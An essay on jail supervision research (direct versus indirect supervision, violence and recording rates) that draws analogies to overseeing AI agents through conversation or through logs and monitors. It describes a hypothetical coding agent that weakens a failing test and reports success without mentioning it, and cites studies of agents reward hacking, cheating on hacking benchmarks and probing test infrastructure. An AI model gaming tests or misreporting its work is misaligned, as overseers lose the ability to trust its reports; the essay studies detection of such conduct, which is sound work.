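# Embedded and Remote Supervision: What Jail Design Research Implies for Overseeing AI Agents

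## Two ways to supervise a jail and two ways to oversee an AI agent

Under direct supervision, a jail officer works inside the housing unit, without a barrier, and manages the inmates through continuous contact with them. Under indirect supervision, officers watch the unit from an enclosed post or on periodic rounds, and call for help when trouble starts. American jails, which hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, have included both types since the 1970s. Researchers have compared the two on violence, what officers know about inmates, and how fast officers respond.

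Companies that use AI agents face a related choice. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. The person responsible for an agent can stay in conversation with it, asking what it is doing and correcting its course, or can review the records of what it did. Which approach finds more problems is an open question. The jail research is relevant only by analogy. No published study appears to test the jail comparison on AI agents, and the two kinds of jail differ in many ways besides where the officer stands.

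### Corridor, booth and pod

In a 1983 article, W. Raymond Nelson sorted recent American jails into three kinds. The article appears in the *Podular, Direct Supervision Jails Information Packet* (1993) from the National Institute of Corrections, the Justice Department agency that trains and advises jail staff. The oldest layout is a rectangle of corridors lined with cells. Officers cannot see around corners, so they have to patrol, and while looking into one cell they can seldom see into the others. Between rounds, inmates are unsupervised and have time to make a weapon or attack someone. How often officers patrol depends on what else the jail is dealing with that day, and inmates can also influence it.

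In the 1960s designers began to build pods, clusters of cells around a shared dayroom, with an officer watching from a secure booth. A booth pod rarely has more than 50 beds, and walls usually divide it into sections of 12 or 16. The officer locks and unlocks the doors electronically. Nelson considered this design better than the corridor but still reactive, because staff in the booth can do little except observe and summon help. Staff unions liked it because it kept officers out of inmates' reach. Nelson traced the idea to Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a circular prison with a watcher at the centre. An Illinois prison built a large version in 1924, and Nelson found it unclear whether the officer there had a better view than the inmates.

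A direct-supervision pod can have much the same floor plan as a booth pod, but without the booth and the internal walls. One officer spends the shift in the room with 40 to 50 inmates. Both the corridor jail and the booth pod count as indirect supervision.

An officer's working day depends on which design the jail uses. *A Comparison of "Direct" and "Indirect" Supervision Correctional Facilities* (Farbstein and Wener, 1989) describes seven institutions that the research team visited in 1988. The clearest example of a booth was at Northern State Prison in New Jersey. It was a glass room on a raised platform in a lobby between two living units, with a locked door between the lobby and the inmates. One officer tours while another stays in the booth, which has a view of the day area and some of the room doors. An inmate who wants a cell opened asks over an intercom in the day area, and the officer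 in the booth works a switch. In this system the officer's main tasks are to run the controls, watch, deal in a limited way with minor infractions and call a response team in a serious incident.

Officers at Roanoke City Jail in Virginia made rounds and watched inmates through glass. Each floor had eight small pods, two in each corner, each holding seven to ten inmates. The officers' station was in the middle of the floor, not next to any pod. On an average day shift, three officers covered the floor. At least one stayed at the station while the others walked to the corners, looked through the glass, and spoke to inmates through the door or opened it a crack. Farbstein and Wener estimated that watching every pod continuously would have taken at least four officers, and more if one had to stay at the station.

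At the Pima County jail in Tucson, Arizona, an officer worked inside a pod of 36 inmates, either at a desk near the entrance or on foot. Inmates could walk up to the desk. Officers had to check the entire unit every 15 minutes, and some made rounds more often. Some chatted with inmates more than others did, depending on temperament, but officers were not supposed to discuss their private lives. Cell doors stayed unlocked except during set lock-down periods, so inmates could move between their rooms, the televisions and the telephones without asking. The officer was expected to notice misbehavior and respond at once, with penalties ranging from the loss of a privilege to a move to a harsher part of the jail. A second officer, in a control station shared by the four pods on the floor, operated the unit doors and kept a back-up watch through windows.

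### From three federal centers to Contra Costa County

*Invention of Direct Supervision* (Wener, 2005) traces the idea to a decade of reform in federal corrections. In the early 1960s the US Attorney General pressed for new kinds of programs and buildings. "Guards" became "correctional officers" and took on more of a counselling role. The Federal Bureau of Prisons also became willing to move officers from control rooms into the inmates' living areas, which it tried first in new prisons.

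The Bureau then applied the method to detention. In 1969, with little experience of holding people before trial, it began planning detention centers for New York, Chicago and San Diego. It hired a different architect for each and forbade them to consult one another. Nelson writes in the National Institute of Corrections packet that the architects arrived at similar designs: units of 44 rooms in Chicago and 48 in the other two cities, arranged around a common space, with no secure control station in the unit. According to Wener, all three centers opened in 1974.

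Most local jails did not adopt the federal method. Many sheriffs and administrators thought federal prisoners were gentler than their own and that the method would fail in local jails. They copied the pod but added the booth, the internal walls and the vandal-proof fittings, so the architecture spread well ahead of the supervision. Nelson, O'Toole and colleagues, in *Direct Supervision Models*, attribute part of the resistance to the new buildings not looking like places of punishment.

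Contra Costa County, California, was an exception. Its officials had visited the Chicago center and noticed how little tension there was. In January 1981 they opened a jail in Martinez where each unit had 45 cells around a two-storey dayroom, with a single deputy inside. They added outdoor yards because an evaluation of the federal centers had found that inmates were bored. By the end of 1983, representatives of more than 250 jurisdictions had visited, but adoption was slow. In 1989 Farbstein and Wener still counted only a handful of direct-supervision institutions outside the federal system, among some four thousand American jails and prisons, though local and state governments were planning many more.

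### What else comes with the officer

Anyone who reads that direct-supervision jails do better or worse on some measure has to ask what "direct supervision" contained. The National Institute of Corrections teaches it as eight principles, running from effective control to justice and fairness. (Scott County, Iowa, in *Direct Supervision*, an undated page about its own jail, lists nine.) O'Toole, Nelson and colleagues (2004), in *Self-Audit Instrument for Administrators of Direct Supervision Jails*, turned the eight into items that a jail can check. Six components matter most for a comparison with AI:

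- Presence. An officer is on the unit whenever inmates are out of their cells.
- Communication training. Officers learn supervision, leadership and interpersonal communication on top of the basic course.
- Authority over privileges. The officer can reward and restrict, and can have an inmate who refuses verbal orders removed from the unit. O'Toole and colleagues treat removal as a precondition of the whole system.
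- Softer furnishings. Carpet, upholstered chairs and ordinary plumbing tell inmates what behavior the staff expect. They are also cheap: in 1983 a china toilet cost about $150 and a vandal-proof steel one about $1,500.
- Screening. Staff identify the inmates who are unlikely to cope, typically five to ten percent of arrivals, and house them elsewhere.
- Small-unit management. The jail divides its population into groups that one officer can handle, 40 to 50 inmates in the early centers and about 64 by 2004.

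These parts depend on one another. Light switches and telephones that inmates can use themselves save the officer from running errands, which leaves time to supervise. Screening inmates and being able to remove them make it reasonable to put one unprotected officer in a room with fifty of them. Farbstein and Wener saw places that had put officers among inmates without the training or the backing of management, and those officers were more likely to feel exposed and in danger. A jail may also be called direct-supervision without having every part of the model. *Watered Down* (Tartaro, 2006) surveyed direct-supervision jails across the country in 2004 to find out whether they fulfilled the complete model.

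So a difference in outcomes between two jails could come from officers talking with inmates, from the carpeting, or from the absence of the most difficult tenth of the inmates. Questioning an AI agent reproduces at most two or three of the six components.

### A coding agent in a company's files

Suppose a company's invoicing program rounds some totals wrongly. A developer gives a coding agent (an AI agent that reads, writes and runs software) access to the company's files and asks for a fix. The agent finds the rounding code, edits it and runs the company's automated tests, one of which fails. It then edits that test so that it no longer covers the case that failed, and runs the tests again. After forty minutes, the agent briefly reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass. Both statements are roughly true, but the agent doesn't mention that it changed the test.

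A run like this leaves a much fuller record than an afternoon in a dayroom, provided somebody configured the system to save it. The record includes the messages between developer and agent, a list of tool calls (each command the agent issued and the result), and a version history with every changed line. It also includes the model's written reasoning, if the model's maker exposes it and the company keeps it. The company's machines may also keep their own logs of programs run and network connections opened. The model writes the agent's summary and reasoning, which may or may not describe accurately what happened. Separate software writes the version history and machine logs, so they are harder for the agent to get wrong, unless it has permission to alter them.

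Oversight through interaction means supervising an agent by questioning and redirecting it through messages. In the example, the developer asks which files changed and why, hears that one was a test, and tells the agent to restore the test and correct the code instead. The developer needs no special equipment and can follow up on anything that sounds odd. However, the method depends on good questions and truthful answers, and a developer who doesn't ask about the tests may not learn that one was changed.

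Oversight through instrumentation means supervising the agent from outside, through logs, recorded reasoning, automated monitors and statistics. A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads an agent's records and flags suspected problems. Here it might flag any run in which the agent edits a test shortly after that test fails. The company could also count how often this happens across a thousand runs, and so find a habit that no single developer would notice. The weakness of this approach is that the records have to be interpreted. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that auditing logs for errors works only if the audit procedure can establish what happened, and that even human reviewers miss mistakes they do not understand well enough to recognise.

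One person can use both methods. For example, a developer can question the agent and then read through the changed lines.

### Where the supervisor is, whether they talk, and what they can do

The jail comparison combines three features that are easy to separate in software: where the supervisor is, whether they talk with those they supervise, and whether they can act. The officer in the pod is close to the inmates, talks with them all day and has real authority. The officer in the booth is behind glass, talks mainly through an intercom, and can operate switches or telephone for help. People and programs that oversee AI agents combine these features in other ways.

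| Supervisor | Position | Converses? | Can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer in the pod | Inside the unit throughout | Yes, as a main duty | Yes: privileges, removal from the unit |
| Officer in the booth | Outside, behind glass | A little, by intercom | Partly: locks doors, calls a team |
| User of the agent | In the working session, often only at its start and end | Yes | Yes: stops or redirects the agent, rejects its changes |
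| Human auditor | Outside, usually after the run | Usually not | Afterwards: can seek to reverse changes or withdraw access |
| AI monitor | Outside, during or after the run | Usually not | Only if its builders gave it a way to pause or block the agent |

On long tasks, the user resembles the officer in the pod less than it first seems. The developer in the example wrote one message, left for forty minutes and came back to a summary, which is closer to the corridor patrol than to the desk in Tucson. The monitor observes the agent more continuously than the user does if it reads each step as it happens, but it never communicates with the agent.

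Officers can also sit near inmates under rules that discourage conversation. Riverfront State Prison in New Jersey had almost the same housing units as Northern State, except that its officers sat at an open desk in the lobby. Inmates were not supposed to approach the desk, but some officers let them. The planners of Northern State thought this desk was too open and put theirs behind glass. When Farbstein and Wener visited Riverfront, the prison was adding a low plastic screen in front of its desk.

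Manheim and Homewood use the power to act to distinguish "control", which prevents failures before or during operation, from "oversight", which either detects and remedies them afterwards or works at the level of policy. Everyday use of "oversight" covers both. An alarm that alerts a human is oversight in their sense, and it prevents a failure only if the human has some control to apply. They also warn about people who have formal power but no real chance to use it. A developer who must approve each of sixty commands and clicks through them is in the session and could stop the agent at any point, but the approvals add little.

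The company partly decides where the boundary falls. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end, which managers can describe as an automated process plus an outside overseer, or as one system that includes a person. A company can describe a monitor that can block an agent's commands in either of these ways. Its choice may well affect who feels responsible when the monitor fails, even though it doesn't change the information the monitor receives.

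If officers in pods learn of more trouble, it might be because they are near enough to hear it, because they ask, or because inmates see some point in telling someone who can do something about it. Each explanation would suggest a different design for overseeing agents, and we cannot tell which is right from a study that compares whole jails.

### Counting what a supervisor finds

We can compare supervision methods as different as a conversation and a log by their detection rates and false alarms. The detection rate is the share of real problems that a method finds. A false alarm is a flag raised where there is no problem.

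Suppose the coding agent weakened a test to get a pass in 20 of 1,000 runs. The monitor flags 64 runs, of which 15 are real cases and 49 are false alarms, perhaps because the test was out of date and needed changing. Its detection rate is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. It raises false alarms on only 5 percent of the 980 clean runs, but these make up more than three quarters of its flags. A more sensitive monitor would probably catch some of the five missed cases but also cause more wasted reviews.

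The same arithmetic applies to conversation. If developers question the agent after every run and uncover 12 of the 20 cases, the detection rate is 60 percent, and a false alarm is a legitimate change that a developer wrongly judges to be a cheat. On these invented figures the monitor does better, but the company might still want both. The conversations add nothing if their 12 cases are all among the monitor's 15, but if the two methods miss different cases, together they could find all 20.

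The 20 is hard to obtain because it must include the problems that nobody found. A detection rate depends on that total, and neither a log of flags nor a jail's incident book contains it. A company can partly solve this by planting known faults in trial runs and counting how many its supervisors catch, but a jail cannot ethically arrange assaults to test its officers.

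## What the jail comparisons found about violence

Most of the researchers who compared the two kinds of jail looked at violence, and most of them found less of it under direct supervision. The early figures showed large differences. In a 1987 article in the National Institute of Corrections packet, Wener, Frazier and Farbstein reported 30 to 90 percent fewer violent incidents in direct-supervision jails than in traditional jails of similar size. Contra Costa County's new jail had 90 percent fewer assaults than its old one. New York City rebuilt the Tombs, a Manhattan jail that a federal court had closed in 1974, and ran it under direct supervision. The new Tombs had 52 assaults in its first two years, about as many as some other city jails might have in a week.

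Comparisons between a new jail and the one it replaced heavily favor the new jail. The old Tombs had crammed so many people into small cages that nobody could control it, and almost any replacement would have been safer. Farbstein and Wener complained in 1989 that most earlier studies had compared a modern direct-supervision jail with its old, overcrowded predecessor. They wanted to compare direct supervision with modern indirect supervision.

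### Thirteen incidents against thirty-two

Farbstein and Wener first mailed a 19-page questionnaire to 67 institutions and got 52 back, 38 from prisons and only 14 from jails. The top administrator answered the opinion questions, and an assistant with access to the records answered the factual ones. The institutions were hard to classify because some administrators said they used indirect supervision but described a building with no control booth. So the team rated each institution from 1 (purely direct) to 5 (purely indirect) and compared only the two ends of the scale.

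| Measure | Purely direct | Purely indirect | Probability of so large a gap by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent incidents in 12 months | 12.99 | 32.04 | Under 10 percent |
| Administrator's safety rating (1 is best, 5 worst) | 1.68 | 2.21 | Under 1 percent |
| Average capacity, in beds | 522 | 540 | No significant difference |
| Construction cost per bed | $39,500 | $41,700 | No significant difference |

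The direct-supervision institutions reported about 40 percent as many violent incidents as the indirect ones. The two groups were similar in size and both averaged about seven years old, so neither size nor age explains the gap.

The gap of almost five to two does not meet the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, so the institutions within each group must have differed a lot from one another, or there were few of them, or both. The difference in safety ratings easily meets the threshold, but the ratings are the opinions of the people in charge. Managers of direct-supervision institutions were also more likely to think direct supervision appropriate, and they probably thought well of their own buildings.

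A bigger problem is that the direct-supervision group was largely federal. Its lower count might reflect federal management or the people federal institutions hold. Farbstein and Wener looked separately at the few direct-supervision institutions outside the federal system and found no fewer incidents than in the indirect group. One jail with a very high count accounted for that result, and the other direct-supervision jails had far fewer incidents than comparable indirect ones. Because leaving out one jail reverses the result, the sample is too small to settle the question.

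The team's visits to seven institutions did not settle the question either. Farbstein and Wener had planned to collect incident records there, but one institution could ignore what another treated as serious, so they gave up and relied on opinions. Inmates in the direct-supervision jails thought officers protected them better. In the direct-supervision prisons, inmates saw less chance of an attack between an officer and an inmate, but a greater risk of attack or sexual assault by another inmate. Those prisons were badly overcrowded and had put two men in rooms meant for one. After the researchers accounted for the shared rooms, inmates seemed to feel considerably safer under direct supervision.

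### Comparisons within one jail system

*Comparative Evaluation of a New Generation Jail* (Williams, Rodeheaver and Huggins, 1999) avoided the federal problem by comparing three facilities in one complex in a large southwestern state: a traditional jail, a barracks under indirect supervision, and a new direct-supervision jail. Violence and disciplinary problems were substantially lower in the new jail. Its staff considered the building more secure but reported only limited advantages in safety, and they were no more satisfied with their jobs than staff elsewhere in the complex. The new jail did not reduce the number of staff needed.

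Three facilities on one site probably draw inmates from much the same pool of arrests, so comparing them is fairer than comparing federal with county institutions. However, staff decide which building each inmate goes to. If they sent calmer people to the new jail's open pods, it would have had less violence regardless of what its officers did.

Following one jail over time mostly removes that worry. *Jail Type and Inmate Behavior* (Bayens, Williams and Smykla, 1997) covers a midwestern county that replaced its corridor jail in March 1988 with a 220-bed direct-supervision jail of eight housing units. After the move, staff filed fewer reports in 51 of 70 categories of rule-breaking. Reports of assaults, sex offenses, weapons, fires, attempted suicides and escapes all fell sharply. If each category had been as likely to rise as to fall, we would expect about 35 to fall, far fewer than 51. The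 categories are not independent, though, since one change in how officers write reports could move dozens of them at once.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of putting an officer in the pod, because the county also got a new building, newly trained staff and a new way of assigning inmates to units at about the same time. The numbers also come from reports by officers whose own job had just changed. The old jail was a corridor jail, so the improvement shows little about whether an officer in the pod does better than an officer in a booth beside it. That choice is the closer parallel to choosing between talking with an AI agent and watching its records.

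In *Effectiveness of the Direct Supervision System of Correctional Design and Management*, Wener (2006) reviewed more than three dozen research reports on direct supervision, including case studies, comparisons between institutions, and comparisons over time. He found that direct-supervision institutions consistently had fewer assaults and other serious incidents. Inmates attacked staff and one another less, and both groups felt safer. The findings on officers' stress and job satisfaction were mixed. Wener also called for further research on a finding that direct-supervision institutions may have more difficulty than others when staff are poorly trained.

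With that many reports in agreement, the result is unlikely to be a fluke, but many of the studies could share the same bias. A county that has spent heavily on a new jail, trained its staff and invited researchers in is probably better run than average, whatever the jail's floor plan. Wener also did some of the research under review, having evaluated the federal centers and the Contra Costa jail and co-directed the 1989 comparison. These problems don't make the review wrong, but I would give more weight to the few reports with a reasonable comparison group than to the number of reports.

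### Selection, newness and crowding

Direct-supervision jails screen out a few arrivals, who may cause much of the violence. If a tenth of inmates commit 60 percent of the violence, a jail that moves them elsewhere and changes nothing else will reduce violence in its ordinary units by 60 percent. That reduction is as large as the gap in the 1989 survey.

The screening objection holds only if researchers did not count incidents in the places where difficult inmates were sent. The 1989 survey counted incidents for whole institutions, so moving an inmate to another unit in the same institution would not have lowered the count. A transfer to another prison would have, and a large system such as the federal one can arrange that more easily than a county can. The objection is therefore stronger against comparisons of single buildings or units, including the three-facility study by Williams and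 colleagues, than against the study of a midwestern jail by Bayens and colleagues. Indirect-supervision jails also separate some of their most violent inmates, which further narrows the difference due to screening.

The newness of a building doesn't explain the results of the 1989 survey, where the two groups of jails were equally new, but it could explain much of any difference between a new jail and the one it replaced. A new building has working locks and fewer blind corners, and its staff have usually just finished training.

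The direct-supervision institutions that Farbstein and Wener visited were all over capacity, while the indirect ones were mostly at capacity with single rooms. Farbstein and Wener thought this crowding might have hidden a larger benefit from direct supervision. Later work gives that argument only patchy support. Tartaro and Levy (2007), in *Density, Inmate Assaults, and Direct Supervision Jails*, analyzed nearly 150 direct-supervision jails. They first measured crowding by dividing the number of inmates in the direct-supervision part of the jail by the number of beds there. This ratio had no correlation with reported assaults on inmates or staff. Measures of social density, which concern how many people share a space, did correlate with assaults between inmates, but the link disappeared once the analysis included other factors.

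*Safety in prison* (McGuire, 2026), a review of 51 studies for the UK Ministry of Justice, also found inconsistent evidence on overcrowding. In 24 Pennsylvania prisons, for example, misconduct rose with crowding up to a certain level and then stopped rising. An Australian study found that crowding did not predict assaults. The crowded sites of 1989 may therefore have been at a disadvantage, but its size is unknown, and a large correction in favor of direct supervision would be a mistake.

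In Tartaro and Levy's strongest result, the best predictor of assaults between inmates was the level of violence between inmates and staff, and vice versa. Some direct-supervision jails evidently have much more of both kinds of violence than others, even though all of them station an officer in the pod. The cause could be the inmates, the management or how thoroughly each jail records assaults.

### Direct supervision in name

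Part of the variation probably comes from jails that use the name without the full system. Tartaro's 2004 survey went to 275 jails, and most of the 150 that replied had not adopted the complete model. Only 40 percent used unit management, in which staff run each housing unit as a small organization, and few provided services to inmates in the pod. In most of the jails, communication training lasted one or two days, although an officer's job under the model is mostly talking to inmates. Very few had tried to make the surroundings more normal. Administrators feared that the public would think them soft. They also feared that inmates would smash ordinary furniture, although research found less destruction in normal surroundings.

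Partial adoption can bias the evidence in either direction. If researchers accept every jail's own label, they mix full and partial versions of the model, and the measured benefit will be smaller than the full model would deliver. Farbstein and Wener reduced this problem by comparing only the purest cases. But the best-known results come from places that committed to the method, such as Contra Costa County and the federal centers. Those results are a poor guide to what happens when a county puts an officer in a bare pod after two days of training, which is closer to the usual arrangement on Tartaro's figures. Adoption may be even less complete than the survey indicates if the jails that didn't respond had implemented less of the model.

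### Buildings without the supervision

Morris and Worrall (2014), in *Prison Architecture and Inmate Misconduct*, tested whether layout alone predicts violence, using data on the entire population of male prisoners in Texas. They used satellite images to sort the prisons into two architectural types, then ran a multilevel analysis, which separates differences between prisoners from differences between the prisons that hold them. Layout was associated with nonviolent misconduct but not with violent misconduct, which suggests that the building is not the main influence on violence.

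This sample is far larger than any in the jail studies, and the result counts against the idea that a better floor plan makes people less violent. It doesn't test direct supervision, because a satellite image shows how the buildings are arranged but not whether the officer inside is at an open desk or behind glass. Two prisons with different outlines can have identical staffing. The result does suggest that the jail studies' findings on violence, if they are real, owe more to what happens inside the pod than to its shape.

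### Placing people by lottery

Random assignment is the best way to address selection bias, because chance rather than a classification officer decides where each inmate lives. No one seems to have randomly assigned inmates to direct-supervision and indirect-supervision jails, but researchers have done something similar with two American prison programs that build closer relations between staff and prisoners.

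In South Carolina, men aged 18 to 25 could apply to live in prison housing units run by a program called Restoring Promise. *Changing Prison Culture Reduces Violence* (Djokovic and Shanahan, 2023) describes a trial of the program that ran from January 2019 to April 2021. The researchers drew 200 applicants at random, placed 100 in the units and left 100 in the general population, and tracked each man's record for a year. Six men in the program group had at least one conviction for a violent infraction under the prison's rules, compared with 15 in the control group. The researchers counted each man in his assigned group, however briefly he stayed in the unit, so the program could not improve its results by removing men who did badly.

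Djokovic and Shanahan report a 73 percent reduction in the odds of a violent conviction, after adjusting for age, custody level and other factors. The raw counts show a reduction of about 64 percent. Both figures are uncertain because they rest on a difference of nine men. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in conviction rates runs from under 1 percentage point to about 17. The trial found no significant effect on general misconduct, injuries or officers' use of force. Injuries may be too rare among 200 people to show a difference, or staff in the new units may have informally settled some scuffles that would have led to a charge elsewhere. The Vera Institute of Justice, which helped create the program, also ran the trial.

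Applicants who lost the draw had about the same record of violence as similar men who had never applied, so the benefit probably would not be limited to people who apply.

It is unclear how much of that benefit came from supervision. *Restoring Promise* (Shanahan, Djokovic and Vasquez, 2023), the full report on the trial, describes units that had retrained staff, but also mentors who were older prisoners serving long or life sentences, and workshops and activities designed for young adults. The mentors live in the unit and are around when staff may not be, so they could account for the whole effect.

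The Pennsylvania unit known as Little Scandinavia is more relevant to the jail question because it centers on the officer's job. It opened in May 2022 at a medium-security state prison in Chester, near Philadelphia. *Prison Reform in the United States* (Subramanian, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit with 64 single cells, a shared kitchen, and more officers per resident than in the rest of the prison. Each resident has a contact officer, who is supposed to know him well enough to help with personal problems and plans for release. Officers and residents cook, eat and play games together, which the state's rules against fraternizing would normally prevent. Most of the prison's roughly 1,100 men are eligible, and residents are chosen by lottery.

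In *US and Nordic prisons not so different as they seem* (2023), an article from NSfK, the Nordic research council for criminology, the sociologist Synøve Andersen said there had been no assaults on staff since the unit opened. Hyatt and Andersen write in *Bringing “Little Scandinavia” to the U.S* (2026) that the unit has had the lowest misconduct of any general-population unit in the prison since the study began, and that early estimates suggest a meaningful reduction in violent incidents. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the unit had almost no violence in 2024, while violence across the state's prisons rose by 21.6 percent.

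The comparison with the state is close to useless as evidence. It compares the level of violence in one 64-man unit with the change in violence across the state's prison system, and a unit with single cells and extra staff might have been quiet in any year. The comparison with other units at Chester is better but still doesn't use the lottery. The National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA) notes that the lottery excludes people with recent violence or misconduct. Those men remain in the other units, so Little Scandinavia would look calmer than its neighbors even if it changed nobody's behavior. The fair comparison is between eligible men who won a place and those who didn't.

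The researchers are working toward that comparison. Data collection for the trial was due to end in 2026, and in March Subramanian and colleagues considered it too early to report definite outcomes. Pennsylvania is already extending the model to three more prisons, according to Axios' *Philly-area prison could reshape how America treats prisoners* (2026), over objections from the officers' union that this could make it harder to keep out drugs and other contraband. Even a clear result from the lottery would not separate the effect of the contact officers from the effects of the single cells, the kitchen and the higher staffing.

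### How much belongs to the officer

Studies of ordinary prisons help a little to separate these parts. In the research that McGuire reviewed, prisons with more officers per prisoner, lower staff turnover and fewer vacancies tended to have less violence, as did prisons where people felt that staff treated them fairly. One study followed 114 federal prisons over eight years and found more violence both during and in the months after periods when staff answered complaints late or rejected more of them. In 240 Dutch prison units, prisoners who had good relations with staff were less likely to have misconduct on their official record and less likely to admit to it in a survey. The survey answers are valuable because they can include misconduct that officers didn't notice.

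These are correlations, and some surely reflect the effect of violence on relationships, since it is easier to be on good terms with prisoners who are not attacking anyone. Still, they make it plausible that daily contact between officers and inmates helps reduce violence in direct-supervision jails. They also suggest that the kind of contact matters. An officer who sits in the pod and ignores complaints would meet the definition of direct supervision but might do very little to reduce violence. McGuire doubts that any factor can reduce violence by itself and thinks that their effects add up.

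Overall, jails that adopted most of the direct-supervision model have usually reported less violence than the jails they replaced or the indirect-supervision jails beside them. The South Carolina trial makes it more likely that a package of this general kind can reduce violence. The reduction is quite possibly large, but the 90 percent figures come from the least reliable comparisons. We still don't know whether moving the officer from the booth to the pod would reduce violence if nothing else changed, which is what someone choosing how to supervise AI agents would most want to learn from the jail evidence.

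A jail could test whether enclosing its open desks changes the number of assaults. When New York rebuilt the Tombs, its designers were nervous about the open desks and made them easy to enclose in glass later, but as of 1987 the city had never used the partitions. Officials could have enclosed half of the desks, chosen at random, and counted assaults in both groups for a year, with similar inmates and the same furniture and training.

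## Why fewer recorded incidents do not show better detection

Even a perfect version of that experiment would leave the question about AI agents open. If the open desks had fewer assaults, their officers might have noticed more of what went on, or they might have noticed no more than other officers but kept inmates from fighting. A company choosing between questioning its agents and reading their records mostly wants to know whether somebody responsible will find out when a problem happens. Nearly all the jail evidence concerns violence, which prevention can reduce without any improvement in detection.

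Direct supervision openly aims at prevention. The direct-supervision officers Farbstein and Wener met in 1988 regularly spoke of "stopping problems before they start", unlike officers in the indirect institutions. An officer who sees two men arguing over a telephone and sends one of them to his cell has probably prevented a fight. The officer noticed the argument, but it will not appear in a count of assaults.

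Overseers can also detect misconduct without preventing much of it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Some submissions were cheats, meaning that they passed an automated check without properly doing the task. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", but 34 percent still cheated after an AI reviewer had caught and rejected a cheat.

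### One count, many possible truths

The number of incidents in a jail's records depends on two things:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share recorded

The share of incidents that officers record is close to a detection rate but usually lower, because an officer can notice an incident and not write it down. A low count alone doesn't show whether there was little violence or poor recording.

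In the 1989 mail survey, jails recorded an average of 12.99 violent incidents a year under direct supervision and 32.04 under indirect supervision. Nobody measured what share of violent incidents was recorded. The table shows what the actual averages would be under four guesses about that share.

| Share recorded, direct | Share recorded, indirect | Actual incidents, direct | Actual incidents, indirect |
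|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 16 | 80 |
| 60% | 60% | 22 | 53 |
| 40% | 80% | 32 | 40 |
| 30% | 90% | 43 | 36 |

The actual numbers of incidents would be equal if the share that direct-supervision staff recorded were about 0.41 times the share that indirect-supervision staff recorded (12.99 divided by 32.04). Below that ratio, the direct-supervision institutions would be more violent. The finding of less violence therefore holds even with a fairly large recording bias. If direct-supervision staff recorded only half as large a share as indirect-supervision staff, their institutions would still have had somewhat fewer incidents.

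The same figures provide no evidence about detection, because all four rows fit the survey equally well. Direct-supervision staff record twice as large a share of incidents as indirect staff in the first row, but only a third as large a share in the last.

Better detection can even make a jail look more violent. Suppose an indirect-supervision jail has 80 violent incidents a year and records 40 percent of them, or 32. It then moves its officers into the pods, and the share recorded rises to 80 percent while the actual number of incidents stays the same. The next annual report will show 64 incidents, and the move will appear to have doubled the violence.

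### Why the recorded share varies

An officer in the pod has more ways to deal with a shove than an officer in the booth. The pod officer can take away an evening's television without writing a report, while a booth officer who has called a response team will almost certainly have to write one. That difference would lower the share of incidents recorded under direct supervision. But the pod officer also hears threats and scuffles that the booth officer doesn't, which would raise the share recorded. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from the 1989 figures which is larger.

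Institutions also disagree about what counts as an incident, and some keep better records than others, so Farbstein and Wener did not use incident records from their site visits. They did keep the counts from the mail survey, although assistants had taken those from similar records. They cautioned that administrators might have described their institutions too favorably, and recommended that future studies collect the data as events occur.

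In the survey item closest to detection, administrators rated how easy it was to watch the living areas. The direct-supervision group averaged 3.60 and the indirect group 2.94. On the printed scale 1 is best, so the direct-supervision group did worse, but the report's text describes its rating as the better one. The ratings of whether direct supervision is appropriate conflict with the text in the same way, so the table probably has the scale backwards for both items. Either way, these are managers' opinions about sightlines, given without any test of whether they could detect anything.

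New surveillance also changes the count. A jail that installs cameras will probably record more fights the following year even if inmates fight no more often, and a company that turns on its first monitor will start recording flagged runs where it had none before.

The number of incidents on a public list of AI incidents depends heavily on how the list defines them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and uses an AI model to sort them into categories. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has only 44 entries, because it includes only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against the user's intentions. Neither list gives the number of agent runs its cases came from.

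The number of recorded incidents also depends on how closely people look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of AI models on hacking exercises. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the Cybench benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis's own project audited 1,518 runs individually and found cheating in 37.1 percent of passing runs when the prompt did not forbid it. The models had cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files.

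These figures are not directly comparable. The audits covered different models, and 37.1 percent of passes is only about 15 percent of all runs, since most runs failed. That is still fifty times NIST's figure, and closer inspection probably explains at least some of the difference.

In the same study, stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. A monitor that looked only for web searches would have shown a bigger improvement than actually occurred.

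### Finding out what a supervisor missed

Testing detection requires a list of problems that doesn't depend on the supervisor. Planting problems provides such a list. Even a jail can do this, by hiding a dummy weapon in a dayroom and timing how long officers take to find it.

Planting is much easier with AI agents, because a company can repeat the same task hundreds of times. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into a well-known set of coding tasks. Software automatically identifies which agents cheated, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. The tasks were designed to measure how often models cheat, but they could also be used to grade supervisors. To compare instrumentation and interaction fairly, a monitor would read every run, developers would question the agent after every run, and researchers would check both sets of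 verdicts against the software's list.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports this kind of result for one automated monitor. The monitor watches programs that AI agents wrote to play video games or to adjust computing capacity to demand. It learns the normal range of simple statistics, such as how often each type of object moves or vanishes within 500 steps, and raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its range. It missed 3 percent of 295 failures in the game Seaquest, 12 percent of 34 in the game Kangaroo, and none of 46 in the computing task. Without access to the program's count of successes, it missed twice as many failures in each game.

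Those numbers are impressive, but no misses in 46 cases is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 6 percent. The monitor responds to any change, whether or not the program fails, so the sensitivity that helps it catch failures also produces false alarms. After learning from five normal Seaquest runs, it raised an alarm on 9 percent of runs where nothing had changed, and after learning from twenty, it did so on 3 percent. A game-playing program also does nothing to conceal a failure, while a coding agent may leave one out of its summary.

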